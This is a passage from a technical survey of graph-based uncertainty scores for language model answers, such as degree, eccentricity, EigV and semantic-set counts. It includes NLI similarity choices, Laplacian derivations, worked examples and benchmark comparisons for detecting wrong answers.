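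Two of their four tasks resemble ordinary question answering. In PreciseWikiQA, the models answer short factual questions based on Wikipedia pages, with reference answers of about six tokens. In LongWiki, they write long answers, and another language model splits each answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. Each answer's quality score combines the number of claims that Wikipedia supports with the share of its claims that are supported, and a score below 0.5 counts as an error. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over the three models.

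| Score | Similarity | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deg | Entailment | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Deg | Contradiction | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Ecc | Entailment | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Ecc | Contradiction | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Ecc | Word overlap | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| EigV | Contradiction | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| EigV | Word overlap | 0.65 | 0.58 |

For long answers, contradiction is clearly better than entailment with both Deg and Ecc. For short answers, Deg does better with entailment, while Ecc does slightly better with contradiction, though the gap of 0.02 for Ecc is too small to mean much. The AUROC estimates for short answers are imprecise because most of the answers were wrong (Llama 2 7B got only 130 of 1,767 right).

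The length of the answers probably explains most of the change. One answer entails another only if it supports everything the other says. The LongWiki answers contained between 19 and 39 claims on average, depending on the model. Suppose an answer contains 35 claims and another answer supports each of them with a probability of 0.95, independently. It then supports all 35 only 17% of the time. Two accurate descriptions of the same person can also include different facts. Entailment probabilities will therefore be low for nearly every pair, whether or not the model knows the subject, and a score based on them will differ little from one question to another. A contradiction can still show up in a long text because it requires only one claim on which the answers disagree.

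Other differences between the two studies may have contributed. Agnimo and colleagues define their NLI probabilities on the two answers without the question, and short answers often mean little without it. They used the default settings of the *LM-Polygraph* library, whereas Lin and colleagues tuned the NLI temperature for each experiment. Agnimo and colleagues judged each score by whether it predicted errors in a single response, while Lin and colleagues' main question-level test used the average accuracy of all the sampled answers.

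Their results also weaken the claim that the choice of score hardly matters. With Llama 2 7B on short answers, EigV had an AUROC of 0.61 and Ecc had 0.70, although both used contradiction weights. Soft similarity did not always beat hard similarity there, since NumSet, which uses hard similarity, had 0.72 and EigV with entailment weights had 0.71. On long answers from the same model, NumSet fell to 0.51, about the same as guessing, while EigV had 0.57 with entailment weights and 0.65 with contradiction weights. A plausible explanation is that ten long answers rarely match completely, so the number of matching groups is about the same for every question.

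Agnimo and colleagues also tested a score called LUQ, which suggests a compromise between the two NLI weights. It leaves out the neutral class and compares only the other two:

a = exp(z_E) / (exp(z_E) + exp(z_C))

Here z_E and z_C are the NLI model's raw scores for entailment and contradiction. Unrelated answers, for which both scores are about equally low, get a similarity near 0.5 instead of near 0 or 1. LUQ then takes 1 minus the average similarity of all pairs of different answers. With a fixed number of answers, this ranks questions exactly as Deg does with the same weights, so the result can be read as another row for Deg. Its AUROC was 0.74 on short answers and 0.65 on long ones, nearly matching entailment's AUROC where entailment was better and matching contradiction's where contradiction was better. This weight is a reasonable starting point when the answer length isn't known in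 advance.

No choice of NLI weight helped on the remaining two tasks, which were staying faithful to a given document and rejecting questions about things that don't exist. Deg and Ecc had an average AUROC of 0.50 or less on both, whether the weights used entailment or contradiction.

Overlap measures that account for word order don't seem to do better either. With Mistral 7B, average ROUGE-L, which rewards words that appear in the same order, had an AUROC of 0.70 on short answers and 0.53 on long ones, compared with 0.70 and 0.55 for Deg with plain word overlap.

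### Directed edges

Averaging the two directions discards information. A pair with entailment probabilities of 0.75 and 0.05 gets the same weight as a pair with 0.40 both ways, but in the first case one answer is probably a more specific version of the other. Da and colleagues keep the two directions separate in their D-UE method. The weight of the edge from answer i to answer j is the probability that i entails j plus the word overlap of the two answers.

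The matrix is then no longer symmetric, so they replace the normalised Laplacian behind EigV with a random-walk Laplacian:

L = I − D⁻¹A

A contains the directed weights, and D is the diagonal matrix of A's row sums. Each row of D⁻¹A gives the probabilities that a walker at one answer moves to each of the others or stays put. The walker tends to move from specific answers to vaguer ones, since specific answers entail vague ones more often than the reverse. The uncertainty score is the same sum over eigenvalues as in EigV, Σ max(0, 1 − λ).

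For a symmetric matrix, the two Laplacians have the same eigenvalues, so the new formula makes a difference only when the directions differ. Take just "Olympia" and "Greece", leaving out the word overlap, which is zero here. With the averaged weight of 0.40, the score is 1.43, or roughly one and a half meanings. With 0.75 in one direction and 0.05 in the other, it is 1.52. (With more answers, a directed graph can have complex eigenvalues, and the formula then needs an extra rule, such as using only the real part.)

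In D-UE, Da and colleagues also use Llama 3 8B to rewrite vague answers as complete claims before comparing them. For example, "These three" becomes "Three students became heroes". After the comparison, they put the directed score and an existing score on the same scale and average them.

On CoQA with GPT-3.5, averaging in the added score raised the AUARC of all eleven existing scores listed. NumSet gained the most, from 0.425 to 0.561, while Deg with entailment rose from 0.537 to 0.562. Deg's AUROC hardly changed, from 0.676 to 0.680. All eleven averaged scores had AUARC values between 0.547 and 0.563, which suggests that the results depended mostly on the added score and little on which existing score it was combined with.

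It is unclear how much of the gain came from the direction of the edges. In Da and colleagues' ablation, the rewriting step contributed less for NumSet than the rest of the method, but the rest includes word overlap, the averaging of two scores, and the directed edges. A fairer test would run the same procedure with averaged entailment weights.

The rewriting step can add content that the original model did not write. For example, it turned "Three high" into "Three high school students became heroes", which is a sensible guess. If the rewriting model fills gaps in the same way each time, it could create agreement that was not in the answers. Da and colleagues leave answers of very low quality unchanged to limit this.

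Their absolute figures are also hard to compare with earlier ones. On CoQA with GPT-3.5, Deg with entailment had an AUARC of 0.54 in their experiment but 0.89 in Lin and colleagues', so only the differences within each study are informative.

### Edges from text features and program behaviour

Ao and colleagues replace the NLI model with the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million image-text pairs to give a text and its matching image similar vectors. The encoder turns each sampled answer into a vector. For each pair of answers, they multiply the two vectors element by element, reduce the result to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis, and derive a single edge weight from it. For vectors of length 1, simply summing the products would give their cosine similarity, a standard measure of how close two texts are. They then compute Deg, EigV and Ecc from the edge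 weights, using the unnormalised Laplacian D − W.

They tested the method, called CSS, on the same three datasets as Lin and colleagues, with 20 answers per question from OPT, LLaMA and GPT-3.5. They report that CSS identified unreliable answers better than the same scores with NLI weights, and that CLIP's features worked better than those of ordinary language models. Their implementation took about 2.3 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the NLI method. This is somewhat surprising, because an encoder processes each answer only once, which means 20 runs instead of 380.

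Unlike the NLI model, CSS can't distinguish contradicting an answer from being unrelated to it, since a product of two vectors measures only how alike they are. It is also symmetric, so it can't show that "Olympia" is more specific than "Greece". Two city names may well have similar vectors even though they are incompatible as answers to the Zeus question. The NLI model takes the question and both answers as input and can classify such a pair as a contradiction.

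For computer programs, text is a poor guide to agreement. Two programs can sort a list correctly with almost no code in common, while changing one "<" to ">" can reverse the result. Code-MUE, a method from 2026, therefore compares programs by how they behave on test inputs. If two programs give the same output on nine inputs out of ten, one could set their similarity to 0.9. This value measures how often the programs actually agree, which an NLI probability does not, and it requires no temperature. But it depends on the choice of inputs. Two sorting programs that differ only on empty lists will look identical unless the test inputs include an empty list.

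## Counting meanings: semantic sets and the sum of Laplacian eigenvalues

A simple way to turn the similarity matrix W into an uncertainty score is to count the different meanings among the sampled answers. This count is called NumSet, the number of semantic sets. Ten answers score 1 if they all mean the same thing and 10 if each means something different.

Kuhn and colleagues tested this count on ten answers per question from a version of OPT with 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the answers had 1.89 meanings on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong, and the count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.79. On CoQA, the averages were 1.27 and 1.77, and the AUROC was only 0.66. Since the answers to a question always have at least one meaning, an average of 1.77 implies that at least 23% of the wrongly answered CoQA questions had answers with exactly one meaning.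 Those questions get the lowest possible NumSet score, the same as a question that the model always gets right.

### Groups that depend on the order of the answers

Kuhn and colleagues form the groups as for semantic entropy, by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group. The pseudocode in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) always uses the group's first member. This shortcut requires agreement to be transitive, meaning that if A agrees with B and B agrees with C, then A agrees with C. Lin and colleagues point out that an NLI model's judgements are not guaranteed to be transitive.

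It fails for the Zeus answers at the previous section's threshold of 0.45. "Olympia" and "Greece" both match "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" but do not match each other, so the result depends on which answer the model gave first.

| Order of the answers | Groups | NumSet |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C or A, C, B | {A, B} and {C} | 2 |
| B, A, C or B, C, A | {A, B, C} | 1 |
| C, A, B or C, B, A | {B, C} and {A} | 2 |

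The order of random samples carries no information, so the difference between 1 and 2 here is noise. This difference can be much larger. Suppose one of ten answers is so vague that it matches the other nine, none of which match each other. NumSet is 1 if the vague answer comes first and 9 if it comes anywhere else.

*HEDGE* (2025), a method for models that answer questions about images, removes the dependence on order by comparing all pairs and then merging any groups that share a match. A, B and C always end up together, because B links the other two. Lin and colleagues also go through all pairs, and their procedure has the same effect if each merge joins whole groups. But with merging, a chain of near-matches can connect answers that have little to do with each other. In the example with the vague answer, merging gives a count of one meaning for nine answers that disagree.

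### Building the normalised Laplacian

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe Lin and colleagues' alternative, EigV, as spectral clustering without the step that assigns answers to clusters. Spectral clustering is a family of methods that find groups in a graph from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix called the Laplacian.

The trio A, B, C is small enough to work through by hand. With hard similarity, W has a 1 for each match and a 1 for each answer's agreement with itself:

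| W | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The degree of an answer is the sum of its row, so the degrees are 2, 3 and 2. The next step divides each entry w(i, j) by √(dᵢdⱼ), the square root of the product of the two answers' degrees. In matrix form this is N = D^(-1/2) W D^(-1/2), where D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The entry for A and B, for example, becomes 1/√6, or about 0.41. Finally, subtracting N from the identity matrix I, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, gives the normalised Laplacian L = I − N:

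| L | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | −0.41 | 0 |
| **B** | −0.41 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| **C** | 0 | −0.41 | 0.50 |

An eigenvector of L is a non-zero list of numbers f, one per answer, that L only rescales, so that Lf = λf. The factor λ is the eigenvalue. A symmetric m-by-m matrix has m eigenvalues, some of which may be equal.

Multiplying the eigenvector (1, 0, −1) by L gives (0.5, 0, −0.5), so one eigenvalue is 0.5. Multiplying (√2, √3, √2), the square roots of the degrees, by L gives (0, 0, 0), so another eigenvalue is 0. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is 1.67 here, so the third is about 1.17.

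### Why zero eigenvalues count separate groups

A connected component is a set of answers that one can travel between along edges, with no edge leading out of the set. The theorem behind EigV says that the number of times 0 occurs among the eigenvalues of L equals the number of connected components. The proof in von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, which Lin and colleagues follow in their appendix, rests on one formula. For any list of numbers f,

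fᵀLf = ½ Σ w(i, j) (fᵢ/√dᵢ − fⱼ/√dⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs i and j. The left side, the quadratic form, is the single number obtained by multiplying L by f on both sides.

Expanding the square on the right confirms the formula. The two squared terms have equal sums, so with the factor ½ they add up to Σ w(i, j) fᵢ²/dᵢ. For a fixed i, the weights w(i, j) add up to dᵢ, so this is Σ fᵢ². The cross terms give −Σ w(i, j) fᵢfⱼ/√(dᵢdⱼ), which is −fᵀNf. The total is fᵀ(I − N)f, the left side.

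The right side is a sum of squares with non-negative weights, so it is never negative. If f is an eigenvector of L with eigenvalue λ, the left side equals λ times the sum of the squared entries of f, so no eigenvalue of L is negative.

Now suppose that f has eigenvalue 0. The left side is then 0, so every term on the right must be 0. Therefore fᵢ/√dᵢ equals fⱼ/√dⱼ whenever an edge joins answers i and j, meaning their similarity is above 0. This ratio is then constant within each connected component.

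The converse also holds. If fᵢ = c√dᵢ for every answer in a component, with the same constant c, then the entry of Nf for answer i is Σ w(i, j) c/√dᵢ = c√dᵢ = fᵢ. Hence Lf = f − Nf = 0. We can choose c independently for each component, so k components give exactly k independent eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0, which proves the theorem.

The three answers form one connected component, so by the theorem there is one zero eigenvalue. This count matches the result of the merging procedure, which puts all three answers in one group, but it may not match the result of the procedure that compares only one member of each group.

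### Partial meanings

With soft similarity, counting zeros is no longer useful. An NLI model almost never outputs a probability of exactly 0, so nearly every graph has a single connected component, however much the answers disagree. But groups with only weak edges between them still produce eigenvalues close to 0. EigV therefore gives each eigenvalue partial credit according to how small it is:

EigV = Σ max(0, 1 − λ)

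An eigenvalue of 0 counts as one meaning, 0.5 counts as half a meaning, and 1 or more counts as nothing. The trio scores 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5, whatever the order of the answers. This seems a fair compromise, since the grouping procedure counts the trio as either one meaning or two. The ten answers, one of which is vague enough to match all the others, score 5.

If similarity is hard and transitive, EigV exactly equals NumSet. In a group of n matching answers, every entry of N is 1/n. The group has one Laplacian eigenvalue of 0, as the theorem requires. Multiplying N by any vector whose entries sum to 0 within the group gives 0, so the group's other n − 1 eigenvalues are all 1 and add nothing to the score.

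The full soft matrix for the five Zeus answers gives these values:

| Eigenvalue of L | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contribution to EigV** | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The total is 2.05. Roughly, the three Olympia answers account for the first whole meaning, "Corinth" accounts for 0.73 of another, and "Greece" accounts for 0.27. The two smallest contributions come from slight differences among the Olympia answers. Spectral clustering normally chooses the number of groups by finding a large gap between successive eigenvalues. The largest gap here, between 0.27 and 0.73, suggests two groups. EigV adds up the fractional contributions instead of choosing a whole number of groups.

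Lin and colleagues give two examples from TriviaQA with ten answers each. One question asks which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters were in. They judge that its answers have between two and three meanings, and EigV is slightly above 2. The other asks what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier. Its answers are more varied, and EigV is almost 6.

Lin and colleagues ignore eigenvalues above 1 because only the smallest ones carry important information about clusters. In the trio, the eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1.17 is proportional to (√3, −2√2, √3). It puts A and C on one side and B on the other, which is the opposite of a cluster because B matches both and they don't match each other. Without the cutoff at 0, this eigenvalue would reduce the trio's score from 1.5 to 1.33, so a pattern that makes the answers harder to group would make them look more consistent.

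### What EigV measures

It is possible to rewrite EigV so that the eigenvalues almost disappear. Without the cutoff, the sum of 1 − λ over all eigenvalues is the sum of the eigenvalues of N, which equals the sum of N's diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry is w(i, i)/dᵢ, and w(i, i) is always 1. The cutoff removes the negative eigenvalues of N, which is the same as adding their absolute values back. Therefore

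EigV = Σ 1/dᵢ + Σ |negative eigenvalues of N|.

For the trio, the inverse degrees add up to 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 1.33. Counting the one negative eigenvalue, −0.17, as zero raises the score to 1.5.

N has negative eigenvalues only if W does. If W has none, EigV is the sum of the inverse degrees, and one can compute it without finding any eigenvalues. This always works for word overlap, because a matrix of Jaccard similarities provably has no negative eigenvalues. A matrix of entailment probabilities can have them, but the soft Zeus matrix does not. Its degrees are 3.30, 3.35, 3.30, 2.50 and 1.35, so its EigV is 2.05. Even in the example with the vague answer, where agreement is about as far from transitive as it can be, the inverse degrees account for 4.6 of the total EigV of 5.

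The inverse degrees also make the score more intuitive. In a group of n matching answers with no similarity to the rest, each answer has degree n and counts as 1/n of a meaning, so the group counts as one meaning. An answer with no similarity to any other has degree 1 and also counts as one meaning.

For the same reason, EigV with hard, transitive similarity does not depend on how many answers share each meaning, and neither does NumSet. Ten answers split nine to one between two meanings score 2, and so do ten answers split five to five, although a model that gives the same answer nine times out of ten is clearly less uncertain than one that splits evenly.

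Soft similarity partly corrects this. Suppose that similarity is 1 between answers in the same group and 0.2 between answers in different groups. In the nine-to-one case, each majority answer has degree 9.2 and the lone answer has degree 2.8, so EigV is 9/9.2 + 1/2.8, or 1.34. In the even split, every answer has degree 6 and EigV is 1.67. The lone answer counts for less because its small similarities to the nine others raise its degree. The correction is partly a side effect, though, because it depends on the two groups having some similarity.

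The identity also shows how much EigV depends on the 1s on the diagonal of W. As von Luxburg notes, the diagonal cancels out of the unnormalised Laplacian, D − W, but it does affect the normalised version. If the diagonal were 0 and every pair of answers had the same similarity, dividing by the degrees would cancel that similarity, and EigV would be 1 whether the answers were 90% similar or 1% similar. A recent application, *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues, 2026), explicitly defines the diagonal as 1.

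### Equal similarities

The simplest soft case is one in which every pair of different answers has the same similarity w. Each answer then has degree 1 + (m − 1)w, and W has no negative eigenvalues, so

EigV = m / (1 + (m − 1)w).

| Similarity w | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 4.17 | 6.90 | 10.26 |
| 0.10 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 6.90 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 3.08 | 3.48 |
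| 0.50 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.31 |
| 0.90 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

EigV is most sensitive to changes in similarity when the answers have little in common. With ten answers, raising every pairwise similarity from 0 to 0.10 nearly halves the score, while raising it from 0.90 to 1 lowers the score by only 0.10. Ten answers with a pairwise similarity of 0.50 count as fewer than two meanings.

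Small errors in the NLI model's low probabilities can therefore have a large effect. For the previous section's ten mostly neutral answers, EigV is 6.90 with entailment weights and 1.05 with contradiction weights. The NLI temperature matters for the same reason. A very high temperature pushes every entailment weight towards 1/3, so EigV can't be much above 2.5 for ten answers, even if they are unrelated.

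### More answers and unseen meanings

Neither NumSet nor EigV can exceed m, the number of sampled answers. A model that chooses evenly among fifty wrong names can give at most ten of them in ten answers. Both scores tend to grow with m because rare meanings are more likely to appear in a larger sample, though adding another "Olympia" to the five Zeus answers would lower EigV from 2.05 to 1.99. A threshold that works for ten answers will therefore usually be too low for twenty, and scores based on different numbers of answers are not comparable.

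In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) treat both scores as estimates of how many meanings a model could produce if one kept sampling. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a small sample. The number of species in the sample is a lower bound on the total, and NumSet is likewise a lower bound on the number of meanings, provided the answers are grouped correctly. If the probabilities of the meanings follow a Zipf distribution, in which a few are common and many are rare, ten answers are expected to miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four meanings.

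A standard correction from ecology, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the number of meanings that occur only once. Many such singletons suggest that further sampling would turn up more new meanings. If k is NumSet and f₁ is the number of singletons, the estimated total is

km / (m − f₁).

With strict two-way entailment, the five Zeus answers form three groups, two of which are singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate is 3 × 5 / (5 − 2) = 5. EigV is 2.05 for the same answers, which is lower than the three meanings already in the sample. McCabe and colleagues regard this as a flaw in an estimate of the total. The Good–Turing estimate has flaws too. It equals NumSet when there are no singletons, and it divides by zero when every answer is a singleton. McCabe and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid that takes the larger of the two estimates, or EigV alone when all the answers differ in meaning.

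To test how well these scores detect wrong answers, they sampled ten answers per question from five models with up to 12 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. They ranked the methods by how often each had the higher AUROC in head-to-head comparisons. EigV's rank was between 1 and 3 with 95% confidence, and the hybrid's was between 1 and 4. Correcting for unseen meanings brought no visible benefit over EigV in this test, possibly because EigV's low values are not errors when the goal is to detect wrong answers. "Greece" is close enough to "Olympia" that counting it as a full extra meaning may exaggerate the model's uncertainty.

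Lin and colleagues' results suggest that EigV also benefits more from extra answers than NumSet does. The table shows the AUARC of both scores with LLaMA, using entailment weights for EigV.

| Answers per question | TriviaQA, NumSet | TriviaQA, EigV | Natural Questions, NumSet | Natural Questions, EigV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76.51 | 79.84 | 27.77 | 35.30 |
| 5 | 78.76 | 82.45 | 28.23 | 37.87 |
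| 20 | 78.78 | 85.01 | 28.18 | 40.42 |

NumSet hardly improves after five answers, while EigV gains another 2.6 points on both datasets. Even with three answers, EigV does much better than rejecting questions at random, which gives about 61 on TriviaQA and 24 on Natural Questions.

More answers don't help in every setting. Kumar and colleagues applied EigV, Deg, Ecc and a lexical score to six AMR parsers, which convert a sentence into a graph of its meaning. For most of the parsers, the prediction-rejection ratio, averaged over the scores, fell as the number of candidates grew from 3 to 10. For one parser it dropped below zero, which is worse than chance. Kumar and colleagues suggest that larger sets contain more diverse candidates, which weakens the link between disagreement and quality. Their use of beam search probably matters as well. Beam search returns the highest-scoring outputs it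 finds, so it has to supply ten different candidates even when the parser strongly favors one, whereas random sampling from a language model can return a strongly favored answer repeatedly.

### The second-smallest eigenvalue

Some researchers use the Laplacian's eigenvalues differently under a similar name. In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) tested uncertainty scores on language models that grade students' work. Their "Eigen" score is 1/λ₂, where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the unnormalised Laplacian D − W. This eigenvalue, called the graph's algebraic connectivity, is 0 if the graph has separate components and grows as the connections between its parts become stronger.

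This score depends mainly on the weakest connection in the graph, while EigV sums contributions from all the answers. The table compares the two scores on three sets of five answers.

| Five answers | 1/λ₂ | EigV |
|---|---|---|
| All agree (every similarity is 1) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Four agree, and one has a similarity of 0.05 to each of them | 4.00 | 1.82 |
| All differ (every similarity is 0.05) | 4.00 | 4.17 |

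A single stray answer has the same effect on 1/λ₂ as complete disagreement. If the stray answer's similarity to the others were exactly 0, λ₂ would be 0 and 1/λ₂ would be infinite. EigV clearly distinguishes a single stray answer from complete disagreement.

Li and colleagues used 14 grading questions and 14 models, and graded each student answer five times. They compared 14 scores and averaged each score's rank across all settings, where 1 is best. By AUROC, 1/λ₂ had an average rank between 7.9 and 9.0, depending on the similarity measure. Their version of NumSet had an average rank of 5.9, but it counts the number of different grades, whereas the graph scores compare the text of the grading outputs, including any written reasons. Two outputs can give the same grade for different reasons, so this result is weak evidence about counting meanings in answers to questions, and it is no evidence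 about EigV, which they did not test.

They also measured how much each score changed as they added gradings one at a time. The score 1/λ₂ was among the least stable, with average ranks between 10.9 and 12.1, partly because it is a reciprocal. Four answers that fully agree have a λ₂ of 4 and a score of 0.25. Adding the stray answer from the table raises the score sixteenfold, to 4, while EigV rises from 1 to 1.82.

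## The degree matrix: how well each answer is supported by the others

EigV is mostly a sum of inverse degrees, where an answer's degree is its total similarity to all the sampled answers, itself included. The Deg scores use the degrees directly. Lin and colleagues reason that an answer with a high degree is well connected to the others, which suggests that the model is confident in that region of meaning. If dⱼ is the degree of answer sⱼ, and D is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal, their two scores are

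C_Deg(x, sⱼ) = dⱼ / m

U_Deg(x) = trace(mI − D) / m²

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. Here each diagonal entry is m − dⱼ, the amount by which answer j falls short of full agreement with the whole sample. The table shows this calculation for the five Zeus answers.

| Answer | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | Degree | C_Deg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁: Olympia | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 3.30 | 0.66 |
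| s₂: Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 3.35 | 0.67 |
| s₃: It was Olympia | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 3.30 | 0.66 |
| s₄: Greece | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| s₅: Corinth | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.35 | 0.27 |

The shortfalls are 1.70, 1.65, 1.70, 2.50 and 3.65. They add up to 11.2, so U_Deg is 11.2/25, or about 0.45, as before. The full sentence has slightly more support than the other two Olympia answers because it is closer to "Greece".

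### What the two scores estimate

A degree is the sum of a row of W, so m − dⱼ is the sum of 1 − w(i, j) over all i. Therefore

U_Deg(x) = (1/m²) Σ (1 − w(i, j)),

where the sum runs over all m² entries of W. This is the average pairwise dissimilarity.

C_Deg has a similar interpretation. Suppose one drew another answer to the same question. How similar would it be, on average, to the answer sⱼ? The other m − 1 sampled answers are independent draws from the same distribution, so their average similarity to sⱼ, which is (dⱼ − 1)/(m − 1), is an unbiased estimate. C_Deg mixes this estimate with the answer's similarity to itself:

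C_Deg = 1/m + (1 − 1/m) × (average similarity to the other answers)

"Corinth" has an average similarity of only 0.09 to the other four answers. Of its C_Deg of 0.27, 0.20 comes from agreeing with itself.

The estimate is noisy when m is small. If the true expected similarity is 0.5, the standard error of the average can be as high as 0.25 with five answers and 0.11 with twenty. The error is that high with hard similarity, where every comparison gives 0 or 1, and is usually lower with soft similarity.

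### The effect of comparing an answer with itself

The 1s on the diagonal of W contribute nothing to the dissimilarity, but U_Deg still divides by m², so it cannot exceed 1 − 1/m.

If δ is the expected dissimilarity between two independently drawn answers, the expected value of U_Deg is (1 − 1/m)δ, so U_Deg underestimates δ on average. Multiplying U_Deg by m/(m − 1) corrects this, and is the same as averaging only over pairs of different samples. The correction raises the score for the Zeus answers from 0.448 to 0.56. With hard similarity, δ is the probability that two random answers differ in meaning, which has the same form as a diversity index used in ecology.

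| Sampled answers, m | Highest possible U_Deg | Expected U_Deg if δ = 0.5 | C_Deg of an answer with no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.05 |

If every question has the same number of answers, the correction multiplies every U_Deg by the same constant. This doesn't change the ranking, so the AUROC and AUARC stay the same. Removing the self-similarity from C_Deg doesn't change the ranking either.

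Uncorrected U_Deg scores are not comparable when m, the number of answers, varies between questions. An application might draw five answers to most questions and twenty to important ones. A question with δ = 0.50 and five answers has an expected U_Deg of 0.40, while one with δ = 0.45 and twenty answers has 0.43, so the uncorrected score ranks them in the wrong order. Thresholds also depend on m. A U_Deg threshold of 0.45 with twenty answers corresponds to 0.38 with five. A rule that rejects answers with a C_Deg below 0.15 would reject an unsupported answer if m is 20, but would never reject any answer if m is 5.

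Only the diagonal entries, which compare each answer with itself, should be excluded when computing Deg. Duplicate answers should be kept, because if the model answers "Olympia" twice, the similarity of 1 between the two copies is evidence that it tends to repeat that answer.

NumSet and EigV have no equally simple correction, because their growth with m depends on how many rare meanings the model can produce.

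### Majority voting by meaning

With hard, transitive similarity, C_Deg is the share of the samples that have the answer's meaning, as in the Paris example. Choosing the answer with the highest degree is then a majority vote in which each sampled answer counts as one vote for its meaning. (Strictly, it is a plurality vote, since the winning meaning may have less than half of the votes.)

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) lists Percentage of Consistency alongside Deg and defines it as the share of answers that match the most frequent one. This share is the most frequent answer's C_Deg with hard similarity.

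The winner's share tends to exaggerate its support. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers. In a sample of five, one of them must appear at least three times. With self-similarity removed, the winner's expected average agreement with the other four is 0.61, but a new answer would match it only half the time. The estimate is biased upward because the winner was chosen for its high degree, and would be unbiased for an answer chosen in advance.

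With soft similarity, voting means choosing the answer closest to all the others, which statisticians call the medoid. This can break ties sensibly. If the sample contains "Olympia" twice, "Corinth" twice and "Greece" once, a vote by meaning is tied. With the similarities in the table, "Olympia" has a degree of 2.5 and "Corinth" has 2.3, because "Greece" is more similar to "Olympia".

But choosing the medoid can also select a wrong answer because it is repeated word for word. Suppose three answers express the same correct idea in different words, and the NLI model gives each pair a similarity of only 0.40. Each has a degree of 1.8. Two identical wrong answers with no similarity to those three each have a degree of 2, so a wrong answer is selected. Hard similarity with a threshold of 0.30 would raise the degree of each correct answer to 3, and a correct answer would be selected instead.

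Vague answers are a problem for hard similarity when matching isn't transitive. In the earlier example, one of the ten answers was vague enough to match the other nine, which all disagreed with each other. The vague answer has a C_Deg of 1 and the others have 0.2, so the vote picks the least informative answer and gives it the highest possible confidence.

*Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) applies the medoid to reasoning. It represents each of 20 sampled chains as a graph of steps and measures a chain's centrality by its total similarity to the other 19. A chain can be typical overall and still contain an isolated hallucinated step, so the method also checks how much support each step has in the other chains. The final score gives centrality a weight of 0.8, and the method returns the answer of the highest-scoring chain.

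### Scoring one given answer against the samples

The C_Deg of a single answer requires only that answer's row of the similarity matrix, while U_Deg requires the whole matrix. With 20 different answers, computing one row takes 38 runs of the NLI model instead of 380. The scored answer can also come from outside the random samples. For example, an application can generate the answer it will show the user at a low temperature, sample other answers at a higher one, and average their similarities to the answer shown. That average contains no self-similarity to remove.

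SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) works this way on longer texts. It samples several more passages from the same prompt and checks each sentence of the original passage against them. In its NLI version, a sentence's score is the average probability that a sampled passage contradicts it, ignoring the neutral class. This score equals 1 minus an average similarity with the same weights as LUQ, but in only one direction, from the sampled passage to the sentence.

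Using one direction of entailment is an advantage with long texts. A passage about a scientist's life can entail the sentence "She was born in Warsaw", but not the reverse. Averaging the two directions, as Deg does, would count this as weak agreement.

A degree can also measure support for a claim, an individual statement in a long answer. *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (2024) builds a graph of claims and sampled answers, and joins each claim to every answer that entails it. The claim's degree then amounts to its self-consistency, the share of answers that support it. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) uses a graded version, the average probability that an answer entails the claim.

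The same graph allows other centrality measures, such as closeness, which depends on a claim's distance to all the other nodes. These require splitting every sampled answer into claims and merging the lists with a language model, whereas the degree requires splitting only the answer under test. For this reason, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) doesn't count the degree as a graph-based score.

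Comparing fewer pairs saves little time overall, because generating the answers takes far longer than comparing them. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) therefore combines a degree score with several other scores computed from the same 20 answers.

### Star graphs

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Black-box LLMs via Star Graphs Connectivity*, also score one target answer against a set of M reference answers. Their graph has the target at its centre and an edge from it to each reference, but no edges between references. The weight sᵢ of an edge is the entailment probability averaged over both directions, as in Deg. They propose three confidence scores:

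- C_Density is the average of the weights, (1/M) Σ sᵢ.
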